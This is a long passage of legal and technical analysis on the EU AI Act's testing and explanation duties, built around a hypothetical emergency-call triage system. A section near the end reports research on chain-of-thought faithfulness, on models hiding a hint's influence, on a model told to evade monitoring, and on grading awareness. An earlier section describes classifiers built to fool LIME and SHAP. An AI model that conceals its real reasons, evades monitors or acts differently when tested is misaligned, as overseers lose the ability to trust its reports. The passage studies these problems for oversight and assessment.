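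A small model that only scores transcripts is unlikely to recognize a test. If the company builds its software on a large language model, recognition is more likely, because the model may detect that every test call starts with the same phrase or that the patients' names are invented. The best remedy is a silent trial, in which the software ranks live calls but nobody sees the result. The model then has very little to distinguish the test from real work.

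### Sandboxes and real-world tests

A provider can also test its system under a regulator's supervision in an AI regulatory sandbox, where it develops and tests the system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authority. Britain's financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, and the EU adapted the idea for the AI Act. The amended Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires each member state to have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. The AI Office may open another for the systems it supervises.

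Ahern (2025) points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that companies may not find sandboxes very attractive. Taking part does not relax the law's requirements, and completing the programme gives a company no presumption of conformity. Companies may also worry about revealing secrets to the authority that will later supervise them. Ahern also fears that national authorities will interpret the Act differently from one another and that companies will look for the most convenient authority.

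Under Article 57, however, authorities cannot fine a sandbox participant for breaking the Act if it follows the sandbox plan and their guidance in good faith, though it remains liable for any damage. Assessors must also take the authority's final report into account in the company's favour. The emergency-call company's main problem is time, because the deadline for opening sandboxes is only four months before the rules for its software start to apply.

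Article 60 lets providers test systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox before release. It covers the uses in Annex III and, since the 2026 amendment, products under Section A of Annex I. The provider must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the plan normally counts as approved. The test may last six months and can be extended once for another six. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

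The people who take part must also give informed consent beforehand. This is a serious obstacle to testing on emergency calls, because a caller whose wife has stopped breathing has no time to go through a consent form. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement but not for ambulance services.

Earlier researchers found ways around the problem under other rules. In Copenhagen, only the dispatchers gave consent. In Sweden, an ethics board allowed the researchers to inform patients by post afterwards, and the researchers lost 17% of the remaining cases because someone declined. It is unclear whether either approach would satisfy Article 60. The company could argue that its test subjects are the dispatchers, but the test may make callers wait longer.

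A silent trial avoids the physical danger, but it still uses callers' data and so needs a legal basis under data protection law. It may also fall under Article 60, since the definition of real-world testing does not require anyone to act on the output. The company should probably ask the authority before it starts. It will then have to decide how to test what dispatchers do with the ranking, which a silent trial leaves out.

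For cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery, the new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI. A state that allows them must adopt its own framework and notify the Commission before putting it into effect. A maker of factory robots therefore has to find a country that permits such tests, whereas a lift maker can use Article 60 anywhere in the EU.

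Article 60a keeps most of Article 60's conditions, including informed consent, but omits the one about reversing or disregarding outputs. That condition is impractical for cars because nobody can undo a car's braking. Without it, the national frameworks will have to specify another way to protect people nearby.

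## What explanations the law requires, and for whom

A dispatcher can't learn from good test results why the software put a particular caller fourteenth in the queue. The AI Act has separate duties to explain an AI system to four audiences, and a provider can satisfy one audience while leaving another with nothing useful.

| Audience | Who must explain | Trigger | Content | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
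| Assessor (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider | The system is high-risk | Its general logic, the design choices and assumptions behind it, what it optimises | Before release, with updates afterwards |
| Deployer (Article 13) | Provider | The system is high-risk | An output that deployers can interpret, plus instructions on accuracy, limits and risks | On delivery |
| Human overseer (Article 14) | Provider, with the deployer's help | The system is high-risk | Enough to notice malfunctions, interpret outputs correctly and override them | Throughout use |
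| Affected person (Article 86) | Deployer | A decision based on the system's output significantly affects someone | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | After the decision, on request |

The explanation given to the assessor covers the system in general. The European Commission's text of Annex IV requires the reasons behind the main design choices. The emergency-call company might have to explain why it designed its score to predict what hospitals later found rather than how quickly past dispatchers sent an ambulance. The file must also include an assessment of which technical measures people need to interpret the outputs. A company may conclude that its users need no explanation tool, but it must still record that assessment, and an assessor can disagree with it.

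Articles 13 and 14 concern different people in the organisation that uses the system. The control room's managers need the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that reduce that accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits and to disregard its output in any particular situation. A dispatcher with a caller on the line has no time to read a manual, so most of this has to come from the screen or from training. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the control room must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

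Article 14 also requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. It doesn't mention the opposite mistake of ignoring a correct alert, which some of the Copenhagen dispatchers made. A short explanation might help with both mistakes if it showed the dispatcher at a glance what the caller had said to set off the alert.

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the affected person's right to an explanation. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, but the person only has to believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A decision that delayed an ambulance would surely qualify. The right covers the systems listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure, so someone injured by an AI-controlled lift door can't use it. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium)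 points out in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

They also need to know that software was involved. Article 26 requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people if a system makes or helps make decisions about them, but it doesn't specify how or when. A recorded announcement at the start of every 112 call would delay help for callers who need it immediately. A control room will probably prefer a public notice, though few callers will have read it.

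### Which duties can make a system fail its assessment

A system can fail its conformity assessment because of Article 11, 13 or 14, but not because of Article 86. Under Article 43, the assessment covers the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 11, 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a later chapter on enforcement and remedies, and it binds the deployer only once the deployer has made a decision about a real person.

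Some failures take much less work to fix than others. If the technical file doesn't explain what the urgency score optimises, the company can add the explanation, as long as someone still remembers what it was. If the instructions omit a known weakness with foreign-language calls, a technical writer can correct them in a day. But if dispatchers can't work out what a score means, or can't move a caller up the queue, the company has to redesign the product.

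Under internal control, the company itself decides in the first place how much Article 13 demands.

### Does Article 13 require explainable models?

People read Article 13 in two ways. On the stronger reading, a high-risk system must be able to explain its outputs, so a provider can't use a model that nobody can interpret. On the weaker reading, the provider only has to supply adequate information and instructions.

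The stronger reading relies on the first paragraph, which requires providers to design and develop the system so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The second and third paragraphs deal with instructions, so the first would add almost nothing if good instructions were enough.

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) goes further and reads the Act as promoting transparency by design instead of post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to account for a finished model's outputs. This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which mentions the "interpretation tools and methods available" without excluding any kind. The AAI Institute's engineering guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, is more moderate and treats explainability techniques as helping to meet the first paragraph.

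The weaker reading also has good support in the text. The system's operation need only be "sufficiently" transparent, and the type and degree of transparency need only be "appropriate". The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which would be an odd qualifier if every high-risk system had to have that ability. Interpreting an output is also different from knowing how a model computed it. For example, most people can use a forecast of a 70% chance of rain without understanding the forecasting model.

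Supporters of the stronger reading can reply that "where applicable" appears only in the list of what the instructions contain, so it can't weaken the separate design duty.

Neither reading seems right as a general rule. The Act doesn't ban opaque models, though its drafters could easily have done so. But the first paragraph sets a requirement for the system itself, so a provider can't make up for an uninterpretable output with a longer manual. The better test is whether the deployer's staff can interpret the output well enough for the particular use, and the answer will differ between products. A police officer who gets a face recognition match can compare the two photographs, so a similarity score with a known error rate may be enough. A dispatcher who sees "urgency 6" has nothing to compare it with, and can't tell whether the software took account of the caller's most worrying remark.

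Under this test, the emergency-call company probably needs to show dispatchers some reasons for each score. It can't be sure, because no harmonised standard on transparency is in force. The amended Article 96, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which could resolve some of the uncertainty. Waiting for them would be risky, because the company might have to replace the model to add explanations later.

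### Does Article 86 affect the design anyway?

Article 86 mentions only deployers, but a deployer can't explain a system that its provider didn't make explainable. Some people therefore conclude that the article also binds providers indirectly.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) give this argument some support in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions for developers of hiring software built on another firm's language model. They argue that if the software's provider can't get enough technical information from the model's developer, the employer may struggle to oversee the system, and job applicants suffer the consequences. They also expect transparency in the design to help deployers give the explanations that Article 86 requires.

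The wording of Article 13 weakens the legal argument that a system must be transparent enough for deployers to answer requests under Article 86. The provider must choose a degree of transparency that lets it and the deployer meet their obligations "set out in Section 3", and Article 86 isn't in that section. An assessor therefore has no clear basis for failing a system merely because a deployer couldn't answer such a request.

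Article 86 also requires less than the argument implies. The control room must explain its own decision, in which the score may have played only a small part. If the dispatcher relied mainly on what the caller said, the control room can explain that without knowing anything about the model. But if the dispatcher simply followed the ranking, the score was the main element of the decision, and saying that the software gave a score of 6 is hardly a meaningful explanation. The argument is therefore strongest where people defer to the system.

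Article 86 is more likely to influence design through purchasing. The control room has to give the patient an explanation, so it has a reason to require an explanation function before it signs the contract. The incentive is modest, because Article 86 is not on the Act's list of breaches with EU-wide maximum fines, and the penalty depends on national law. A control room with only one possible supplier will also have trouble insisting on the function.

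### When Article 86 starts to apply

Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, the date given on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page. Prajescu and Confalonieri give 2 August 2027, but the July amendment delayed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, so Article 86 kept the Act's general starting date. Article 13 doesn't apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Deployers therefore seem to owe explanations sixteen months before providers have to make their systems interpretable.

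Hardly anyone can use the right under Article 86 yet, because the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the delayed part of the Act. The exemption for older systems covers deployers as well as providers. If the control room buys its software in early 2027 and the design stays the same, a patient may not have the right until August 2030, the deadline for public authorities.

People have invoked it in court anyway. In November 2024 the Sofia District Court sent the Court of Justice 17 questions in a case about a customer's unpaid phone bills, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The customer argued that Article 86 covered the company's automatic calculation of fees. In July 2025 the Sofia court made another request in a case between the same parties. The Court of Justice rejected that request as manifestly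 inadmissible for lack of information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

Smith (2026) wrote in May, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, that neither the 2024 request nor a similar one, C-245/25, could succeed on Article 86 yet. The telephone case has a further problem, because billing is not among the uses in Annex III.

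In C-245/25, the national court asked whether a deployer satisfies Article 86 if an expert has verified the system's result, according to EU Law Radar, a website that follows EU cases. The answer should probably be no. An expert's approval may show that the result was right, but the person affected by the decision still wouldn't know what it was based on.

### The data-protection right to an explanation

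People can already use an older right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such decisions, Article 15 entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A ranking of emergency calls may count as a "solely" automated decision even if a dispatcher makes the final choice. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same could apply to a control room whose dispatchers almost always follow the ranking. The control room would then also need a legal basis for automated decisions. This would probably have to be a law that authorises the practice and protects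 callers, since they can hardly give explicit consent in an emergency. Control rooms therefore have a good reason to make sure that dispatchers really decide.

The leading judgment on what the person must receive is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in 2025. A mobile operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to do so.

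A Vienna court then asked an expert what the company should hand over. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and other people's scores over a year so that she could check the calculation.

The Court of Justice held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form she can understand. A bare formula doesn't meet that standard, and neither does a detailed account of every step. The complexity of the system doesn't relieve the company of this duty. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

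The company had also relied on trade secrecy, but the Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that considers some of the information secret must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the ruling leaves open when and how companies should consult the authorities and gives the authorities more work.

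This is a sensible compromise on secrecy, but it only partly addresses the Vienna court's main worry, that a company could give a false explanation. The woman can check the data about herself and ask for her credit profile, but she can't check whether the explanation matches what the software did. An authority can demand everything it needs to find out, but usually someone has to complain first, and people have little reason to complain about an explanation that seems plausible.

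Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an essay arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because the GDPR still overshadows it. That is probably true for fully automated decisions. But Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, and providers must design high-risk systems for human oversight. Article 86 could therefore cover most of the decisions that the GDPR excludes with the word "solely". It has no procedure for trade secrets, so courts may well borrow the one from the Austrian case.

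### One call and four explanations

Suppose a woman rings 112 on a busy evening because her husband is sweating and his jaw hurts. He has no chest pain and is talking normally. The software gives the call a score of 6 out of 100 and puts it fourteenth in the queue. The dispatcher leaves it there, and the ambulance takes 50 minutes. The man has had a heart attack and survives with lasting damage.

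Each audience should receive something like this:

| Audience | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Assessor, in the technical file | "The score estimates the chance that the patient's life is in danger. We trained the model on hospital diagnoses. Words about breathing, consciousness and chest pain affect the score most. In tests, the model missed more heart attacks when callers reported no chest pain. We accepted this because a lower alarm level would have doubled the false alarms." |
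| Deployer, in the instructions | "Of every 100 calls with a score of 6, about 6 are life-threatening. Scores are less reliable for heart attacks without chest pain. Train dispatchers to ask about other symptoms before they rely on a low score." |
| Dispatcher, on the screen | "6/100. Lowered by: no chest pain, talking normally. Raised by: sweating. Little effect: jaw hurts. Less reliable for heart attacks without chest pain." A button next to the text moves the call up. |
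| Patient, in a letter | "Software estimated how urgent your call was and suggested fourteenth place. A dispatcher saw the suggestion and kept it. Your score was low mainly because your wife told us that you had no chest pain and were talking normally. If she had reported chest pain, the software would have put you third." |

Only the explanation on the screen could have helped the man that evening. A dispatcher who noticed that the jaw pain had little effect on the score might have moved him up. This assumes that the score really did depend on the listed words, which the company would have to check.

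The last sentence of the letter follows the Court's suggestion in the Austrian case. To write it, the control room has to rerun the call through the same version of the model with one detail changed. This is possible only if the company has built in a way to do so and kept the old version. The control room must also have kept the record of the call, but Article 26 generally requires it to keep the logs for only six months.

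The letter explains the man's score better than it explains his place in the queue, which also depended on thirteen other patients. A full explanation of his place would reveal facts about their health, so the control room should describe their calls only in general terms. If he insisted on more and the GDPR applied, the control room would have to give the details to the data protection authority or a court.

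If the man had died, it's unclear whether anyone could have asked for the letter. Article 86 gives the right to a person "subject to a decision", which may not include his widow. The GDPR doesn't protect the data of the dead, although member states can make their own rules. The widow would probably have to rely on an inquest or a claim for damages.

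## Producing explanations and checking that they are true to the system

The reasons on the dispatcher's screen, such as "no chest pain", help only if they match what the model computed. Researchers call the degree of this match fidelity. The company can build a model that people can read directly, or use a separate method to explain one that nobody can read. With a separate method, the company can choose any model, but it has to check the explanations as well as the model.

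### How the main methods work

A readable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. The model itself is the explanation, so the explanation can't differ from how the model works. Examples include short decision trees, lists of if-then rules, and points systems, such as one that adds 40 points if the patient isn't breathing and 10 if they are over 70.

LIME explains a single output of an opaque model by building a simple stand-in for it, called a local surrogate. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe the procedure, which for an emergency call would go like this:

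1. Make many altered copies of the call, for instance by deleting some of the facts.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the real call.
4. Fit a linear model, which adds a fixed amount for each fact, to the weighted scores.

The result is the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, x′ stands for each altered copy, π is the weight, and Ω is a penalty for using many facts. The amounts in g are the explanation.

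SHAP divides the gap between this call's score and the average score among the facts. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. With d facts, fact i gets

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of facts that leaves out fact i, and v(S) is the model's score when it is given only the facts in S. In other words, SHAP adds the facts one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the score changes when fact i is added.

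Most models can't run with a fact missing, so the company must decide how to represent a fact as "not known". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares the options. One fills the gap with values from other calls, which can create impossible patients, such as one who isn't breathing but is talking normally. Another averages over calls that share the known facts, which is harder to estimate. In general, the two give the same attributions only if the facts are independent of each other, and medical symptoms rarely are.

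A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the result, such as "if your wife had reported chest pain, you would have been third". Most people understand these explanations immediately, but several may be true of the same call, and the company chooses which one the patient sees.

The company can also extract rules by training a decision tree to imitate the model's scores across many calls, or by using a method called Anchors to find a short rule for one call. Such a rule might be that anyone who is unconscious and not breathing nearly always scores above 80.

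### A Shapley example

Suppose a model estimates the risk of cardiac arrest from two facts. The risk score is 0.10 with neither fact known, 0.50 with "not breathing" alone, 0.20 with "seizure" alone, and 0.40 with both. Two facts can arrive in two orders:

| Order | "Not breathing" adds | "Seizure" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Not breathing" first | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| "Seizure" first | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
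| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The attributions add up to 0.30, the difference between 0.40 and 0.10, but the explanation is still misleading. The seizure raises the score when it is the only known fact and lowers it when the patient isn't breathing. These effects cancel out in the average, so a dispatcher would conclude that the seizure made no difference.

A cardiac arrest can begin with jerking movements that a caller mistakes for a seizure. The model would lower the score for such a patient, and nothing on the screen would make the dispatcher suspicious.

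The company could report the combined effect separately, as 0.40 − 0.50 − 0.20 + 0.10 = −0.20. The dispatcher would then see +0.40 for "not breathing", +0.10 for "seizure" and −0.20 for the combination. That works for two facts, but with twenty facts the company would have 190 pairs to report. A counterfactual is clearer here, such as "without the seizure, the score would have been 0.50".

LIME gives a different answer from the same four scores. If each missing fact halves a copy's weight, "not breathing" gets about +0.27 and "seizure" about −0.03. Both calculations are correct, and the results differ because LIME gives more weight to copies close to the actual call.

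### Which method suits which audience

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten methods for explaining opaque models. They rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, in three groups:

- **Faithfulness:** whether the explanation includes only facts that matter, omits none that do, and covers the model's full rationale.
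- **Robustness:** whether similar inputs get similar explanations, and how easily someone could manipulate them.
- **Complexity:** how short and how detailed the explanation is.

They then decided which properties each explanation duty in the Act calls for. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. The final score is the average across the groups that apply.

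They also excluded methods that don't give the kind of explanation required. LIME, Anchors and counterfactuals explain individual outputs, so they can't provide the general account in the technical file. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows how the average output changes with one input, so it can't explain an individual decision to the person affected.

| Audience | Best overall scores, out of 1 |
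|---|---|
| Assessor (Article 11, Annex IV) | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, PDP 0.70 |
| Deployer and overseer (Articles 13 and 14) | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, PDP 0.65 |
| Affected person (Article 86) | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to extract rules. By the same formula, the counterfactual method DiCE also scores 0.67 for affected persons, and LIME scores lowest at 0.40. Sovrano and colleagues suggest using SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence and presenting the result to laypeople as rules or counterfactuals.

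That is reasonable advice, but the ratings behind it are weakly supported. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers revised every one from the literature without running the methods themselves. SHAP received 5 out of 5 for omitting nothing relevant, although it did omit something relevant in the seizure example. Averaging the ratings also lets high scores on other properties offset a failure on a mandatory one. Anchors came second despite getting the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers consider mandatory under Article 86.

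The researchers checked that their rankings hold when the legal weights change, but they didn't vary the property ratings, which are less certain. They also left out readable models used on their own, so a company can't use the scores to decide whether it needs an opaque model. They say that a high score doesn't prove compliance.

### Testing fidelity and stability

The most direct test of fidelity is to change a fact and rerun the model. An assessor could take 200 test calls, remove from each the fact its explanation ranks highest, and see whether the score changes by about as much as the explanation implies. Removing facts that supposedly had no effect is just as important. In the seizure example, removing such a fact would expose the problem, because the score would rise from 0.40 to 0.50.

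A surrogate can also be tested by how closely it reproduces the model's scores, but a good overall fit isn't enough. In the example, LIME's linear model accounts for about 89% of the weighted variation in the four scores but misses the interaction.

To test stability, the assessor runs the method twice on the same call, then on a version with harmless changes in wording. Small technical choices can also affect the explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, replaced exact ages with age bands while keeping the classifier fixed. SHAP values changed substantially in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the set-up, although the predicted class stayed the same. The order of importance hardly changed, so a ranked list of reasons would have been safer to show than the exact amounts. When Patel repeated the calculation, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent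 than SHAP.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen explanation methods contradict each other. The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets. When each method ranked the 11 most important words for a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave fewer than one in ten of those words the same rank. LIME and SHAP agreed much better on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order.

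In a separate online study, 86% of responses showed that people either settled conflicts between explanations by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them. An engineer under pressure could easily pick whichever explanation looks better in the technical file.

A more recent credit-scoring study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), found a similar pattern. LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important features, but LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A bank that had to give a rejected applicant one main reason would give a different one depending on which method it used.

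Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which method is right, because each defines importance differently. They want anyone who publishes an attribution to state the assumptions behind it. An assessor should ask for those assumptions, then rerun the model with the disputed fact changed. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because SHAP and LIME both gave the seizure almost no importance.

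### Sanity checks and deliberate deception

An explanation should change if the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the model. The test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. The pictures from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same. Two others, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed.

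The same researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which left no real pattern to learn, and some methods still produced plausible pictures. A simple edge detector, which uses no model, gave similar results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the random-weights test to a newer kind of image model, and the maps did change. Passing this test shows only that an explanation depends on the model, and the explanation may still describe the model badly.

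The emergency-call company could retrain its software on shuffled urgency labels and produce the explanations again. If "not breathing" still ranked first in every serious call, the explanations would probably reflect which words are common in such calls.

A dishonest provider is harder to deal with. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that classified people purely by race or sex, then added a component that detected the artificial copies that LIME and SHAP create. The system discriminated against real people but used a harmless feature to classify the copies. The table shows how often this stopped the sensitive trait from ranking first in the explanation.

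| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida | 100% | 84% |
| Crime in 1,994 US communities | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

In the attack on SHAP, the disguised classifiers reproduced the original biased decisions in only 75% to 91% of cases. Researchers have since worked on defences, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

An assessor can catch this trick by comparing the classifier's real decisions by race. The classifier still discriminates against real people, so the comparison would reveal the bias without a better explanation method. Explanations are a poor substitute for testing the software on each group of callers.

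### Trials with users

A faithful explanation can still make people worse at their job. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which a supposedly interpretable model made people less able to notice and correct its mistakes, possibly because the extra detail distracted them.

The company could extend the kind of randomised trial that researchers ran in Copenhagen and Sweden. Some dispatchers would see no score, some the score alone, and some the score with reasons. If the trial used recorded calls, it could include many that the software is known to rank wrongly. The most useful results would be how often each group corrects those rankings and how long they take. The company would learn very little from asking dispatchers whether they like the explanations, since people may like an explanation that makes them overconfident.

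### When a language model explains itself

If the software uses a large language model, the company can ask it for its reasons. Many such models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats this reasoning as faithful if the answer depends on the written steps, and as unfaithful if the model can get from the question to the answer without using them.

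Researchers often test whether a model's explanation is true to how it reached its answer by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In tests by Chen and colleagues in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 exam questions and 41,832 runs. Those models mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time.

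Young also searched for keywords and found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time, but the final answer did so only 28.6% of the time. A dispatcher who saw only the final answer would usually not learn that the hint had influenced it.

These rates are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and exam questions are very different from emergency calls. But even the best model's explanations sometimes left out something that had changed its answer, so a provider can't assume that stated reasons are complete.

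Reading a model's reasoning more carefully doesn't establish that it explains the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes the steps that look important to a reader from those that affect the answer, and cites evidence that models often keep writing long after their answer is settled.

Newer models are not necessarily easier to check. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that it can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone.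 But a dispatcher needs to know the actual reason for a score, while a monitor only has to find something suspicious.

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computation, can provide some independent evidence. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares a model's internal states with its written reasoning and finds that faithful and unfaithful reasoning develop differently across the network's layers. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that interpretability tools detected signs of grading awareness in a model when its reasoning didn't mention being graded.

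An assessor could use findings like these to show that a stated reason is incomplete, but they don't yet fully explain why one call scored 6 and another 60. Obtaining them also requires access to the model's internals, which Annex VII allows a notified body only as a last resort.

The emergency-call company can run its own hint test without that access. It could add a line such as "previous call-taker thinks the caller is drunk" to a thousand test transcripts and count how often the score changes, then count how many of the written reasons for the changed scores mention the line.

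A safer design uses the language model only to pick out facts from the call and a readable points system to calculate the score. Young describes similar earlier work by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into a small program that computes the answer. The dispatcher could compare each listed fact with what the caller said. But the points system would ignore anything not on its list, such as a strange noise in the background.

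### Should high-stakes systems have to be readable?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 paper that people should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. An explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the person affected can't tell where. She also disputed that readable models are generally less accurate, finding that simple models often do about as well when the data is well organised, such as a person's age and criminal record.

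Later theory supports part of her case. Günther, Szabados and colleagues proved that common explanation methods reveal something reliable about a model only if the model is simple enough, and they build on that result in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026). SHAP, for instance, works as people expect if each input contributes its own amount to the output regardless of the others. So these methods are most trustworthy for models that are almost readable without them.

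The main argument for opaque models is accuracy. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep neural networks often outperform simple ones, which is most plausible for sound, images and free text. Suppose an opaque model recognised 98% of cardiac arrests and a readable one 95%. In a city with 900 arrests a year, the readable model would miss 27 more, which few patients would accept in return for a clearer explanation afterwards.

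A decision tree with 500 branches is readable in principle but too large for a person to follow in practice. Even a fully transparent model can discriminate through a fact closely correlated with ethnicity, such as a postcode, so someone still has to test for that.

A general ban on opaque models would therefore sacrifice too much accuracy in areas like emergency calls, but providers should have to show evidence that the opaque model is more accurate. They could be required to build a good readable model first and report how much worse it performs on the same test calls. Annex IV already requires a description of the main design choices and trade-offs, so the comparison would fit in the technical file. If the difference were negligible, an assessor would have good grounds to ask why the provider chose the opaque model.

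### Explanation Cards

Günther and colleagues propose attaching an Explanation Card to each explanation. The card specifies where the explanation holds and what the reader can and can't conclude from it. The provider has to work this out in advance, because the reader has no way to do so.

In one example, which uses old data, a bank rejects a loan applicant and suggests saving 100 German marks. The card adds that the advice also holds for larger savings, but not if the applicant opens a current account, and that a new job could change the result. An applicant who wasn't told this might save the money and be rejected again.

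Another card is for a doctor using software that predicts heart disease. In one of the researchers' models, raising a particular patient's age and keeping everything else the same lowered the prediction because of an interaction, as in the seizure example. A doctor would naturally conclude that predicted risk rises with age if the SHAP values for age rose from younger to older patients. The card plots the 50 most similar patients with two lines that show the largest and smallest change in the prediction. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't read the SHAP values as the effect of age.

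The researchers argue that cards could help providers comply with Article 13 and give deployers material for the explanations they must provide under Article 86. This is plausible, but they haven't yet tested the cards on users, and each explanation method and use needs its own card design. The SHAP card is far too technical for someone to use during a call.

For the call with the seizure, a dispatcher's card might look like this:

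| Part | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Score | 40 out of 100 |
| Reasons | "Not breathing" raised the score. "Seizure" lowered it because the patient isn't breathing. |
| What would change it | Without the seizure, the score would be 50. |
| Limit | A reported seizure does not rule out a cardiac arrest. |

The technical file would hold the rest, including the assumptions behind the method and how often the stated reasons passed the fidelity test on similar calls. If the reasons often fail, the screen should show the score without them, since a wrong reason could lead a dispatcher to trust a wrong score. The company would then have to determine whether dispatchers can still interpret the output as Article 13 requires, and it might need a simpler model.

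## How medical devices and aircraft with AI are certified

Medical and aviation regulators were certifying critical software long before the AI Act. By 2025 the US medical regulator had authorised more than a thousand AI devices, many with little published clinical evidence. Aviation authorities, by contrast, have approved almost no machine learning for tasks on which a flight's safety depends.

### How EU law classes medical software

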